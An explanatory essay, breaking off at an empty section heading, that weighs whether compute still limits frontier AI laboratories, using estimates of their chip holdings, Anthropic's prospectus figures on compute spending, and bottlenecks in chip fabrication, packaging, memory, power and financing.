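# Does access to compute still limit frontier AI? Custom chips, AI-assisted research and the evidence

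## What compute is used for, and four ways it can be a limit

Compute is the computing power that companies use to develop and run artificial intelligence. It comes from specialised chips in data centres. The frontier laboratories, the companies that build the most capable AI models, spend billions of dollars a year on it. Epoch AI, a research institute, tracks five of them in its *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026): OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI.

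For about a decade, more compute has reliably produced better models. Some people now argue that compute no longer limits the leading laboratories, because chips are easier to get and AI systems have begun to help with the research that improves their successors. Whether this is true depends partly on the figures and partly on what "limit" means, because people use the word in at least four ways.

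### Chips, operations and three uses

A neural network, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, is essentially a huge collection of numbers, and running one takes a vast number of multiplications and additions. An accelerator is a chip built to do many of these calculations at once. The best-known accelerators are Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs), a type of chip once used mostly for video games. Google's tensor processing unit (TPU) and Amazon's Trainium do the same kind of work, but they are custom accelerators, which each company had designed for its own data centres.

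Compute is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each of which is a single addition or multiplication. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) defines the compute of a training run as the total arithmetic in it, counted in FLOP. For whole data centres, analysts prefer to count in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would supply the same computing power. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) puts the largest known data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, at about 1.5 million H100-equivalents.

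A laboratory uses compute in three ways. Training compute goes into the run that produces a released model. During this run, the network processes vast amounts of text and other data while software adjusts its numbers step by step. Experimental compute goes into trial runs and tests that never reach the public. Inference compute runs the finished model, for example to answer paying customers or write code for the laboratory's own researchers.

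Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent around $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, of which only about $500 million went to the final training runs of released models. Most of the rest went to small-scale trials, basic research and producing synthetic data (text generated by one model to train another). The estimate covers one company in one year and relies on press reports of its spending.

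Much of the hardware can serve any of these purposes, so they compete for it. *The desperate hunt for AI computing power is upending Silicon Valley* (Hindustan Times, October 2026) describes an example at Google, which paid $2.7 billion to bring back the researcher Noam Shazeer in 2024. Less than two years later, Shazeer told one of his teams that Google had cut the team's compute in favour of another project. He left for OpenAI shortly afterwards.

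### Getting more out of the same compute

Better methods and training data let a laboratory reach the same capability with less training compute. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) define algorithmic efficiency, A, as the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability, so A doubles when the compute needed halves. In their example, matching the text-prediction score of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, took about one seven-hundredth of the original training compute by 2026. That means A grew by a factor of roughly 2.5 a year.

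Effective compute is A multiplied by training compute, T. Suppose a laboratory trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP in a year when A is 1. A year later, better methods reach the same ability with a third of the arithmetic, so A is 3. The laboratory also doubles its training run to 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Its effective compute is now 3 × 2 × 10²⁵ = 6 × 10²⁵, so the new model should be about as good as one trained with the old methods on six times the original compute. Effective compute would have tripled even if the training run had stayed the same size, and the argument that compute is not a limit starts from this gain.

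Something like this happened with GPT-5, which outperformed its predecessor, GPT-4.5, on many useful tasks, including coding and search, and probably took less training compute, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't*. The saving came from post-training, the stage in which a laboratory refines a model after its first long pass through the data. But Epoch AI warns against concluding that GPT-5 took less compute to develop overall, since the experiments behind it needed more. A counts only the arithmetic in the final run, so a laboratory can raise A by using a lot of compute on experiments, which the formula leaves out.

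Simple multiplication also assumes that an improvement is worth the same at every size of training run, which is false for many improvements. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) therefore lets the gain vary with compute. If an old method needs C operations, the new one needs C divided by f(C), where f can grow as C grows. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates this with made-up numbers. A mixture-of-experts design, which switches on only part of the network at a time, might reduce the compute needed by a factor of 1.1 in a run of 10²⁰ FLOP and by a factor of 4 in a run of 10²⁵ FLOP.

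Cunningham and colleagues work through an extreme case in which capability equals compute (T) multiplied by the smaller of T and the quality of algorithms (A). Better algorithms then help until A catches up with T, and after that they do nothing until someone adds compute. Nobody claims the world works exactly this way, but if it partly does, some of the progress that people credit to better algorithms came from scaling up compute.

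### Two yardsticks for capability

One measure of AI progress is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from 41 benchmarks, or standard tests, into one score per model. Epoch AI estimates the tests' relative difficulty using models that have taken several of them, and gives more credit for success on the harder ones. The scale has no natural unit, but for reference, Cunningham and colleagues put Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 one point above Claude Opus 4.7 and 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025.

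METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous or far-reaching abilities, developed the time horizon. It is the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%, with length measured by the time a skilled human would need. When *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure, the time horizon of OpenAI's o3 was about 110 minutes. This means o3 had even odds of completing a task that would take a skilled human that long. It does not mean o3 could work unattended for 110 minutes.

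### Four things "limited by compute" can mean

The simplest limit is a shortage, when a laboratory cannot buy all the compute it wants at the going price and soon enough for it to be useful. A company that has the money for chips but must wait two years for them faces a shortage. A start-up's lack of money for chips is a funding problem and doesn't count as a shortage in this sense.

Compute can also be a limit in terms of returns, meaning that extra compute would still bring extra progress. Economists express this as an elasticity, the percentage by which an output changes when one input rises by one percent. Cunningham and colleagues suggest estimating it inexpensively by asking research managers how much more they would achieve with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both.

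People also use the phrase to explain leadership, as when they say that the laboratory with the most compute will have the best model. Compute does seem to determine which companies can compete at all. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* puts Anthropic's spending on compute in a single year at more than ten times that of two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Zhipu AI, combined. But compute seems to explain much less about which company leads within the top tier. Anthropic was "almost certainly well behind OpenAI" in compute in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, yet Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) names those two as the leading companies. The same essay counts five companies that have been able to pay for a cutting-edge model and finds that three of them are getting little success for the money.

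The broadest claim is that AI improves as fast as it does because total compute grows as fast as it does. In *Trends in AI*, Epoch AI calls the story of AI progress "dominated by scale" and reports that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. The formula for effective compute gives a rough check. Cunningham and colleagues take from earlier work an estimate that A grows threefold a year. If T grows fivefold, effective compute then grows fifteenfold. Because the two factors multiply, the fair way to divide the credit is by logarithms, which makes compute's share ln 5 / ln 15, or 59%. But Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold a year for A, with a plausible range from twofold to fiftyfold. At tenfold, compute's share drops to 41%. Both percentages assume that A would have grown just as fast if T had not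 grown, which scale-dependent improvements put in doubt.

More compute can speed up progress even at a laboratory that can already buy all it wants. Suppose that an invented laboratory, Larkfield, can rent as many accelerators as it likes at the market price. It stops at 100,000 because past that point it gets more from a dollar spent on researchers. Larkfield has no shortage of compute. Suppose also that its rate of software progress rises with the 0.45 power of its research compute, an exponent that Tadepalli (2026) uses in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*. If Larkfield were given another 100,000 chips for research, doubling its research compute, its rate of progress would be multiplied by 2 to the power 0.45, an increase of about 37%.

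If a rival has half of Larkfield's chips but a better model, compute does not explain which company leads. Progress at both companies might still become very slow if the world's stock of accelerators stopped growing.

### The argument that compute no longer binds

The opposing argument has three premises:

1. Leading laboratories can now get enough chips.
2. Custom chips have ended their dependence on one seller, Nvidia.
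3. AI-assisted research yields gains without more chips.

The three premises bear on different questions. If chips were plentiful, the shortage would be over, and custom chips matter mainly as a reason to expect that. Only the premise about AI-assisted research bears directly on whether growth in compute sets the pace of the field. All three premises could be true at Larkfield even if being given more chips would still speed up its work.

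*Why AI Labs Are Starting to Look Like Sports Teams*, published by the venture-capital firm Sequoia Capital in 2025, opens with a claim close to the premise about supply: "With compute more abundant, talent is the new bottleneck in AI." Falling chip rents, unwanted capacity or laboratories turning down offers of more would support that claim, but 2026 brought rising rents and rationing, which count against it. A one-year contract for Nvidia's H100 cost 60% more per hour than a year before, according to figures from the consulting firm SemiAnalysis in the Hindustan Times report, although chips of that age should get cheaper as newer ones arrive. In *The compute bottleneck could be good for tech innovation*, Albergotti (2026) reports that several frontier laboratories said they feared they had bought too little compute. Rents are better evidence about start-ups than about the largest companies,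 which sign long contracts or own their data centres.

The strongest evidence that custom chips ease the compute limit would be a laboratory that moved a large share of its work off Nvidia hardware at modest cost, or that kept to its schedule when Nvidia could not deliver. Shipments alone are weaker evidence. Broadcom, the chip company that supplies TPUs to Google, doubled its TPU shipments between the second and third quarters of 2026, to 2 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Even that increase would show little if TPUs merely took factory space and memory that Nvidia would otherwise have used, or if a laboratory came to depend on Google, a competitor, instead of Nvidia.

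The premise about AI-assisted research is the hardest to test, because laboratories have been adding chips all along. The strongest evidence for it would be a laboratory whose compute stayed flat while AI took over more of the research and its models kept improving at least as fast as before. If progress sped up but the speedup shrank after adjusting for growth in research compute, that would count against the premise.

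The closest thing to a test so far is METR's assessment of Anthropic, which Anthropic commissioned and METR published in November 2026. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic's benchmark scores had risen as much in one year as they previously would have in two, and attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance, "with substantial uncertainty". Anthropic redacted the evidence METR had found most useful, so outsiders cannot check the reasoning. Tadepalli objects that when a laboratory's researchers become more productive, it has a strong reason to buy more compute to test their extra ideas. When he allows for that, AI's share of the acceleration falls below half. His figure comes from a model rather than Anthropic's accounts, but his analysis identifies the quantity that would have to be known.

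Anthropic writes in *When AI builds itself* that the trend towards AI systems designing their own successors holds "given enough compute". How much is enough depends on whether research effort can substitute for experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure this in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, using data on four laboratories from 2014 to 2024. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, describe the findings as inconclusive.

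## How much compute the leading laboratories have and what they spend it on

The leading laboratories rarely disclose how many chips they use, so outsiders estimate the number from electricity capacity, cloud bills, chip sales and occasional leaks. In September 2026, Epoch AI published such estimates for the five laboratories it tracks. They cover the chips that each laboratory has for research and for running its models, whether it rents them or gets them from a parent company. They exclude chips that a parent company rents to outside customers.

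The table gives the estimates in H100-equivalents. Epoch AI estimates a 90% probability that the true figure for the end of 2025 is within the range.

| Laboratory | End of 2024 | End of 2025 | Range for end of 2025 | Main evidence for 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 384,000 | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Power capacity disclosed by OpenAI |
| Google DeepMind | 420,000 | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Google's chip stock and a guess at DeepMind's share |
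| Anthropic | 209,000 | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | Power capacity from a leaked OpenAI memo |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 248,000 | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Meta's chip stock and a guess at the laboratory's share |
| SpaceXAI | 203,000 | 0.64 million | 0.59–0.79 million | Company statements about its data centres |

The combined central estimates rise about fourfold in one year, from about 1.5 million to about 6.1 million. The ranking is less certain than the growth, and the order of OpenAI and Google DeepMind could easily be reversed. OpenAI's lead over Anthropic is more certain, partly because OpenAI had raised about 50% more money in 2025.

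### From electricity and chip sales to an estimate

OpenAI has disclosed the electrical capacity of the data centres it uses: 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and an expected 1.9 at the end of 2025. To estimate the number of chips from this capacity, Epoch AI assumes that the chips OpenAI added each year had the same mix of models as Nvidia's sales, after a delay for installation. The mix matters a lot because newer chips do more work per watt. An H100 draws about 1,450 watts, including its share of the surrounding computer equipment, so a gigawatt runs about 690,000 of them. Nvidia's newer GB200 draws about 2,090 watts but does the work of 2.53 H100s, so a gigawatt of GB200s is equivalent to about 1.2 million H100s.

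Epoch AI checks the power-based estimate against press reports that OpenAI spent $16.3 billion on cloud computing in 2025. At the rental prices of the time, that spending equates to 1.64 million H100-equivalents, close to the 1.74 million estimated from power. The two methods agree less well for the end of 2024, giving 506,000 from spending and 384,000 from power.

The estimate for Anthropic starts from a memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts, about three-quarters of OpenAI's own power. OpenAI may have wanted its rival to look small, and Epoch AI allows for a larger error in this estimate. Press reports suggest an even wider gap between the two companies, with Anthropic's cloud bill for 2025 at $6.8 billion, or 42% of OpenAI's. Anthropic may have added most of its capacity late in the year, or paid less because it uses many Google and Amazon chips. A later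 figure of $7.3 billion for Anthropic's compute and infrastructure spending in 2025 narrows the gap only slightly. It comes from a draft of Anthropic's share prospectus, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic posts USD 80.7B loss despite revenue surge ahead of IPO* (2026), which relays a Wall Street Journal report.

Amazon built a data center campus in Indiana for Anthropic as part of Project Rainier. Epoch AI estimates that the campus held about 700,000 Trainium2 chips at the end of 2025, equivalent to 470,000 H100s. Anthropic also rented many other chips from Amazon and Google, so a total of more than a million H100-equivalents is plausible.

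Google DeepMind's compute is hard to separate from the rest of Google's. Epoch AI estimates that Google owned about 5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 and had about 3.4 million of them running. Google's finance chief said that around half of the company's machine-learning compute serves Google Cloud, which rents out computing power and sells businesses access to Google's Gemini models. Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind's work uses 35% of the cloud half and 57% of the other half. That is 46% of the running total, or roughly 1.6 million H100-equivalents.

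Meta poses the same problem because it uses many of its chips for recommender systems, the software that picks which posts and advertisements people see. Epoch AI assumes that about half of Meta's compute goes to the frontier laboratory, but calls this "pretty rough". SpaceXAI has the narrowest range in the table because its parent company, SpaceX, has published details of its data centres.

Some weaknesses affect all five estimates. H100-equivalents are based on the speeds on manufacturers' specification sheets, which differ from real performance. Epoch AI also counts the chips available to a laboratory without estimating how many sit idle. It treats sales through cloud companies differently for different laboratories. It counts the chips on which Amazon and Google sell access to Claude models as Anthropic's, because Anthropic pays for them. It leaves out the chips on which Microsoft sells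 access to OpenAI's models, because OpenAI doesn't pay for them, and including them could raise OpenAI's total by up to about 25%.

### A minority of the world's chips

Chip companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). About 16 million of them were operating by then if installation takes three months, or about 12 million if it takes six. On these estimates, OpenAI used between 10% and 15% of the world's working AI compute, and the five laboratories together probably used less than half. Epoch AI describes these figures as more tentative than its usual data.

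The September estimates are consistent with this. They total 6.1 million, or 38% of 16 million. The share would be 51% if the denominator were 12 million, but a longer installation time would also reduce the estimates for Google and Meta, which are calculated from the number of chips sold.

The AI chips that the leading laboratories don't use run recommender systems, serve cloud customers and smaller AI developers, and power models for images, biology and robotics. The leading laboratories can therefore grow faster than the world's chip stock for a while by taking a larger share of it. OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold a year through 2025, while the world's stock grew about threefold. Epoch AI calculates that if OpenAI and Anthropic together started with 20% of the world's compute and kept up that difference in growth rates, their share would double in two and a half years and reach about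 80% within five. After that, they could grow only about as fast as the industry makes chips. Epoch AI calls the calculation naive, but it suggests that the two companies' present growth depends partly on taking a larger share of the world's chips, which may be possible for only a few more years.

For 2026 there are plans and contracts but no comparable estimates yet. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute that year, about three times as much as in 2025. Epoch AI expects OpenAI's capacity to more than triple, because newer chips provide more compute per dollar. Anthropic agreed in May to rent all of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data centre, which has about 280,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2.

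### What Anthropic's accounts reveal

Anthropic's own accounts, in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), are better evidence than a rival's memo. The filing, made on 26 October, contains the company's prospectus, which a company must publish before selling shares to the public. A company can be held liable for false statements in a prospectus, so it has a strong reason to get the numbers right.

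Compute and infrastructure cost Anthropic $8.95 billion between January and June 2026, nearly four times the $2.33 billion of the same months in 2025, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026). Downing (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, breaks the bill down by use:

| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | Amount | Share of the bill | Kind of figure |
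|---|---|---|---|
| All compute and infrastructure | $8.95 billion | 100% | Disclosed |
| Serving paying customers | $2.38 billion | At most 27% | Disclosed, as cost of revenue |
| Free access to Claude | $0.64 billion | 7% | Press estimate |
| Training, research and internal use | $5.93 billion | 66% | Press estimate |

Cost of revenue is what a company spends to deliver what it sells. It sets an upper limit on compute spending for paying customers, so at least $6.57 billion of compute spending went to other uses. The amount spent on free access is an estimate, but even a large error would leave research and internal use as the biggest item. That item combines final training runs, experiments and Anthropic's own use of Claude, so it doesn't show how much went to each.

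These are also shares of money spent, which can differ from shares of computing power used. For example, a laboratory might train on expensive new chips and serve customers on cheap old ones.

Anthropic's compute bill kept rising through the year. It was $5.6 billion in the second quarter, according to UA.News' *Anthropic commits up to $567 billion for computing capacity* (2026), which leaves about $3.4 billion of the first-half total for the first quarter. In the third quarter it reached about $10 billion, as Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth* (2026) reports from an amended version of the filing. The amended filing also shows that compute and infrastructure expenses for the first nine months were $14.4 billion, or 329%, higher than a year before, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026). That implies a nine-month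 total of about $18.8 billion. Subtracting about $9 billion for the first half leaves $9.8 billion for the third quarter, close to the reported figure.

For a time, Anthropic's revenue grew much faster than its compute costs. In the second quarter, revenue was 1,368% higher than a year earlier and compute costs were 300% higher, so revenue per dollar of compute nearly quadrupled. Anthropic may have learned to serve customers with less compute, but the ratio would also rise if customers paid more or if research took a smaller share of compute spending.

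Revenue per dollar of compute then fell from about $2.07 in the second quarter to about $1.70 in the third. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million to an operating loss of $567 million. The company attributed the loss largely to $5 billion of capacity secured through short-term commitments, which cost significantly more than multi-year contracts.

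OpenAI has published no prospectus, so estimates of how it divides its compute spending rely on press reports and Epoch AI's analysis. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent around $8 billion on compute for research and development in 2025, about half of its total compute spending. In 2024, it spent about $5 billion out of a reported cloud bill of $6.8 billion, or nearly three-quarters. If both estimates are right, research spending on compute rose by about 60% in a year, but its share of the total fell because the cost of serving users rose faster.

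Google's accounts are harder to interpret. Its parent company, Alphabet, spent $16.76 billion in 2025 on "Alphabet-level activities", which it describes as mainly shared AI research and development. The figure includes salaries, legal costs and philanthropy. Epoch AI treats it as weak evidence that DeepMind had about a million H100-equivalents for research, which would be well over half of its estimated total compute.

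### Why a smaller training run can need more compute

Epoch AI estimates that final training runs took only about 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024, though the share may have changed in the two years since. The largest training run that Meta disclosed in 2025, for the unreleased Llama 4 Behemoth, used 32,000 H100 chips. That is about an eighth of the 248,000 H100-equivalents that Epoch AI thinks Meta's laboratory had at the end of 2024. This rough comparison uses chip counts at one moment rather than compute over a year, but it also suggests that a laboratory can carry out its biggest run with a small part of its hardware.

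This helps explain why GPT-5's training run was probably smaller than GPT-4.5's. A laboratory has good reason to cut back on pre-training when an extra dollar adds more capability if spent on post-training. But finding out which kinds of post-training work takes experiments.

Suppose a laboratory spends $5 billion on research compute, including $500 million on final training runs. Halving the cost of those runs would save $250 million, or 5% of the budget. If the laboratory also increased its whole research budget to $8 billion, as OpenAI seems to have done between 2024 and 2025, the saving would be small compared with the $3 billion increase. OpenAI released both GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 in 2025, when its total compute grew more than fourfold.

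The fall in training compute from one OpenAI model to the next is weak evidence about whether compute still matters. To show that it no longer does, OpenAI would have had to make the same progress while its research compute stayed flat. The reduction may also be temporary, since a laboratory that keeps expanding post-training will eventually need a lot of compute for that too. Epoch AI expected training compute to rise again with GPT-6.

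Experiments now share the research compute budget with inference for internal coding. OpenAI stated in July 2026 that this inference had grown 100-fold in six months as a share of its research compute. OpenAI counts it as research because it helps the company's own staff. The figure is self-reported, and OpenAI did not give the starting share, but it must have been 1% or less because a share can't exceed 100%. If coding inference started at 0.1% of research compute, it reached 10%, about as much as final training runs took in 2024, and if it started at 0.5%, it reached half.

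Anthropic has reported that more than 90% of contributions to its codebase in September 2026 came from Claude, according to Financial Express. Writing that code takes inference compute, and testing the ideas in it can also take experimental compute.

### Which use is short of compute, and for whom

Anthropic would probably put its next chip into research, including the models that help with it, which suggests that research is where it is shortest of compute. Its revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, nearly seven times the cost of revenue. If it had been turning away many customers who would have paid at that rate, it would have had a strong reason to move chips from research to serve them. But it kept about two-thirds of its compute spending in research and internal use, so it was either meeting most of the demand or valued the research more than the lost sales. This inference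 is uncertain because an extra customer may pay less, or need more compute, than the average one.

It is clearer that Anthropic was short of compute overall. The company told investors in the draft prospectus that its needs had exceeded what some cloud partners were willing to provide, according to Asianet Newsable, and Downing quotes the filing's description of the company as "compute-constrained". Companies list nearly every conceivable risk in a prospectus, so these statements alone would be weak evidence. Anthropic also paid so much extra for short-term capacity that it turned a profit into a loss, which is stronger evidence. It could have used that capacity for customers or for research, so the purchase shows a general shortage but not which use caused it.

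There is less evidence for OpenAI, but it is similar. When Epoch AI last estimated OpenAI's research compute, final training runs used a small part of it, experiments used much more, and internal coding was growing fast. A final run can be hard to schedule because it needs many chips working together for weeks or months. But for a company with more than a million H100-equivalents, the larger problem is probably the queue of experiments waiting for compute.

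SpaceX chose to rent some of its compute to a competitor rather than keep it all for its own laboratory, SpaceXAI. In May 2026 it rented Anthropic a data centre with capacity equal to about 44% of the compute SpaceXAI was using at the end of 2025. SpaceX was expanding Colossus 2 at the same time, so SpaceXAI still had about 1.1 million H100-equivalents by the middle of 2026, according to Epoch AI.

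Google has more AI compute than any other company, yet it agreed to rent 110,000 GPUs from SpaceX starting in October 2026. DeepMind shares Google's chips with cloud customers, search and advertising, so its research teams can still run short. Meta's laboratory competes for compute with recommender systems that support an advertising business of more than $200 billion a year. Getting more compute at either company depends partly on persuading management.

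Smaller developers with budgets like those of MiniMax and Zhipu AI may be unable to afford even the final training run of a frontier model.

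## What limits the supply of compute

Anthropic can afford more compute than it can get. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by thezvi, reports that the company had $112.4 billion in cash and $19.3 billion in short-term investments at the end of June 2026, yet it told investors that it was short of compute. Before a laboratory can use an accelerator, the chip has to go through several factories, and a data centre has to be built and connected to power. A delay at any of these steps can hold up the rest.

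### Making the chip

Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes the chips for most leading accelerators on discs of silicon called wafers. Its most advanced factories, or fabs, were already running at full capacity in spring 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *The AI rush is hitting a bottleneck*. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said that building a new one takes two to three years. Epoch AI estimates four to five years for a cutting-edge fab, including planning and other delays.

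TSMC has roughly doubled its pace of construction, from an average of four fab phases a year to nine, according to Tom's Hardware's *Analyzing TSMC's fab expansion roadmap* (2026). It plans to expand capacity for its newest generation of chips by 70% a year through 2028. But a fab that TSMC starts now will add little supply before 2028. For example, an extra plant in Tainan, Taiwan, should begin volume production in the first half of 2028, according to UDN's *台積電法說會／全年美元營收估增44% AI 需求強勁、2奈米加速放量* (2026).

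TSMC is also wary of building too much. Its capital spending fell from about half of sales in 2022 to a third in 2026. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026) reports that in October the company raised its forecast for 2026 sales growth to 44% but kept its investment budget at $60–64 billion. Other suppliers have been cautious too. According to Hindustan Times, about 50 of the largest hardware suppliers planned to raise capital spending by only half between 2024 and 2026, while five big cloud and internet companies planned to triple theirs to more than $750 billion.

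After making the processor, TSMC has to package it with memory. In its CoWoS ("chip on wafer on substrate") process, the two sit side by side on a layer of silicon that carries data between them. World Journal's *台積電號召夥伴 加入衝刺先進封裝* put the packaging shortfall at about 20% in June 2026 and reported that analysts expected it to halve within the year.

By October the signs were less encouraging. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* cited supply-chain reports that TSMC was considering raising CoWoS prices by up to 20%, which TSMC had not confirmed. The wait for new equipment, previously three to six months, had grown to as long as eight. Nvidia's Blackwell chips also reportedly take three to four times as long to test as the previous generation, which ties up TSMC's existing equipment.

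Industry estimates in the same article put packaging capacity at about 106,000 wafers a month in 2026 and 227,000 in 2027. The research firm DIGITIMES expects demand to average about 180,000 a month in 2027, according to UDN's *2027年先進封裝晶片由台積電主導 CoWoS 外溢帶動 OSAT 需求增5.5倍*. If capacity rises steadily from the first figure to the second during 2027, it will average about 167,000, roughly 8% below demand. TecnoAndroid's *TSMC CoWoS* (2026) relays a slower schedule, from 130,000 a month at the end of 2026 to 260,000 at the end of 2028, which would leave capacity about 10% below demand in 2027. These estimates come from different firms and could easily be wrong by more than either gap. Google's TPUs need the same packaging lines as Nvidia's GPUs, so ordering one instead of the other doesn't avoid the packaging limit.

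### Memory and servers

The memory in these packages is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that feed data to a processor very quickly. The South Korean company SK hynix supplies nearly half of it. SK hynix (2026) forecast in October that demand for memory would exceed supply through 2030, because new production lines take a long time to build. Its HBM customers want twice as much as it can deliver, according to Mediafax's *Cererea pentru cipurile AI este de două ori mai mare decât oferta* (2026). However, customers who expect to get only part of an order may ask for more than they need.

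Korea JoongAng Daily's *SK hynix says DRAM, HBM booked through 2029* (2026) reports that SK hynix also said its HBM and ordinary memory were "effectively sold out" through 2029. That claim includes sales still under negotiation, and signed long-term contracts cover a little more than half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028. SK hynix has a reason to talk up the shortage, since worried customers sign longer contracts. But its operating profit was 80% of revenue in the third quarter, which would be very hard to achieve if customers could easily buy elsewhere.

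The packaged accelerators then go into servers, along with networking gear and general-purpose processors (CPUs). CPUs have become scarcer because AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, use them to coordinate the steps. The investment bank Morgan Stanley estimates that agents need one CPU for every GPU, compared with one for every 12 GPUs in a chatbot system.

Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that buying tens of thousands of GPUs took about half a year. It also notes that CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, needed about three months to put new hardware into use in May 2025 but only weeks by the end of that year.

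### Buildings and electricity

An ordinary data centre takes one to two years to build. Epoch AI puts the time at 2.1 years for one that draws a gigawatt, roughly enough power for a million American homes. SpaceXAI, however, built the first part of Colossus in 122 days.

Large projects can also run late. The developers of OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, originally planned to finish it in March 2026, but it may not have full power until mid-2027, according to Palladium's *Wiring Capital to Compute* (2026). They also dropped an expansion of nearly a gigawatt even though they had secured the money for it. Palladium blames operational and financial problems, so a lack of electricity was not the only cause.

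Epoch AI estimates a wait of two to three years when a site needs its own large power plant, though American plants have historically taken two to six. A developer can save time by starting with land that already has a large grid connection and permits. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) gives this as one reason Anthropic is spreading a build-out over five sites, where several developers can work at once.

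Local opposition could also slow the construction of data centres. In April 2026, Maine's legislature voted to ban new data centres above 20 megawatts until November 2027, but the governor vetoed the bill. Lawmakers in more than ten other states were considering similar measures. By one count, opposition and lawsuits blocked or delayed $156 billion of American projects in 2025. According to The Information, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has estimated that a gigawatt of capacity can cost as much as $50 billion. At that price, the affected projects come to about three gigawatts, more than OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025. But the count includes delayed projects, so the permanent loss was smaller.

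For the largest buyers, chips seem to have been a tighter limit than data centres in 2026. Ivan Chiam of SemiAnalysis said there were too few chips to fill the data centres then under construction. TSMC sent teams to the United States to inspect building work and electricity supply, and Wei reported that the cloud companies were ready. Wei was speaking to investors, but TSMC had good reason to check, since it would lose a lot of money if it expanded its fabs and customers had nowhere to put the chips. Construction delays can still hold up smaller companies. Hindustan Times reported that the AI start-up Arcee lost a compute deal because its partner's data centre was late.

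### Who pays before the chips arrive

Epoch AI argued in August 2026 that financing is unlikely to be the first obstacle to more compute. Its main evidence is a programme that Anthropic announced in November 2025, when Anthropic's annualised revenue was below $9 billion. Investors agreed to lend $34.5 billion for more than a gigawatt of TPUs and about $15.2 billion for data centres to house Anthropic's chips. Much of this money was in place within months, before Anthropic's revenue rose sharply.

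For the TPUs, a separate company borrows money to buy the equipment and leases it to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's payments go towards the debt. If Anthropic stops paying, the lenders can sell the equipment, and Broadcom has promised to cover most of any remaining loss on $30 billion of the debt. Broadcom helps to make TPUs, so it gains when Anthropic uses more of them. Most of the protected debt pays 5.75% interest, while the unprotected $4.5 billion pays 8.5%. Google gives lenders similar support for the data centres.

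Broadcom protects 87% of the TPU debt, so the deal tests lenders' willingness to lend to Anthropic with Broadcom's help more than their willingness to lend to Anthropic alone. The companies behind the deal want to finance more than 20 gigawatts for frontier laboratories through 2028. At $34.5 billion per gigawatt and with the same protection, 20 gigawatts would require $690 billion from lenders, and Broadcom would have to support $600 billion of it. These totals are probably too high, because the first deal bought more than a gigawatt and Broadcom's exposure shrinks as Anthropic pays. But even half as much would be ten times the size of the first deal, and so a very different test of lenders and Broadcom.

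At the end of September 2026, Anthropic also had spending commitments of about $895.4 billion, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* (2026), nearly seven times the cash and short-term investments it held in June. Anthropic can cancel some of these contracts, but Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* estimates that it must pay at least $417 billion regardless. The article also reports that Anthropic's quarterly revenue growth slowed from 145% to 45%, and describes a fear at the International Monetary Fund that disappointing AI profits would lower share prices, make debts harder to repay and wipe out promised revenue all at once.

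The Information goes further and calls capital, rather than compute, the main bottleneck. Its article introduces a panel of executives from Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda, which borrow heavily to buy chips and rent them out. For companies like these, capital may well run out before the supply of chips does. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reports that investors sold shares in CoreWeave and Nebius in October because they doubted that such businesses could earn enough to justify their debts. Anthropic and OpenAI rent most of their compute, so financial trouble at their suppliers could affect them even while lenders are still willing to fund the laboratories themselves.

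### What rents reveal

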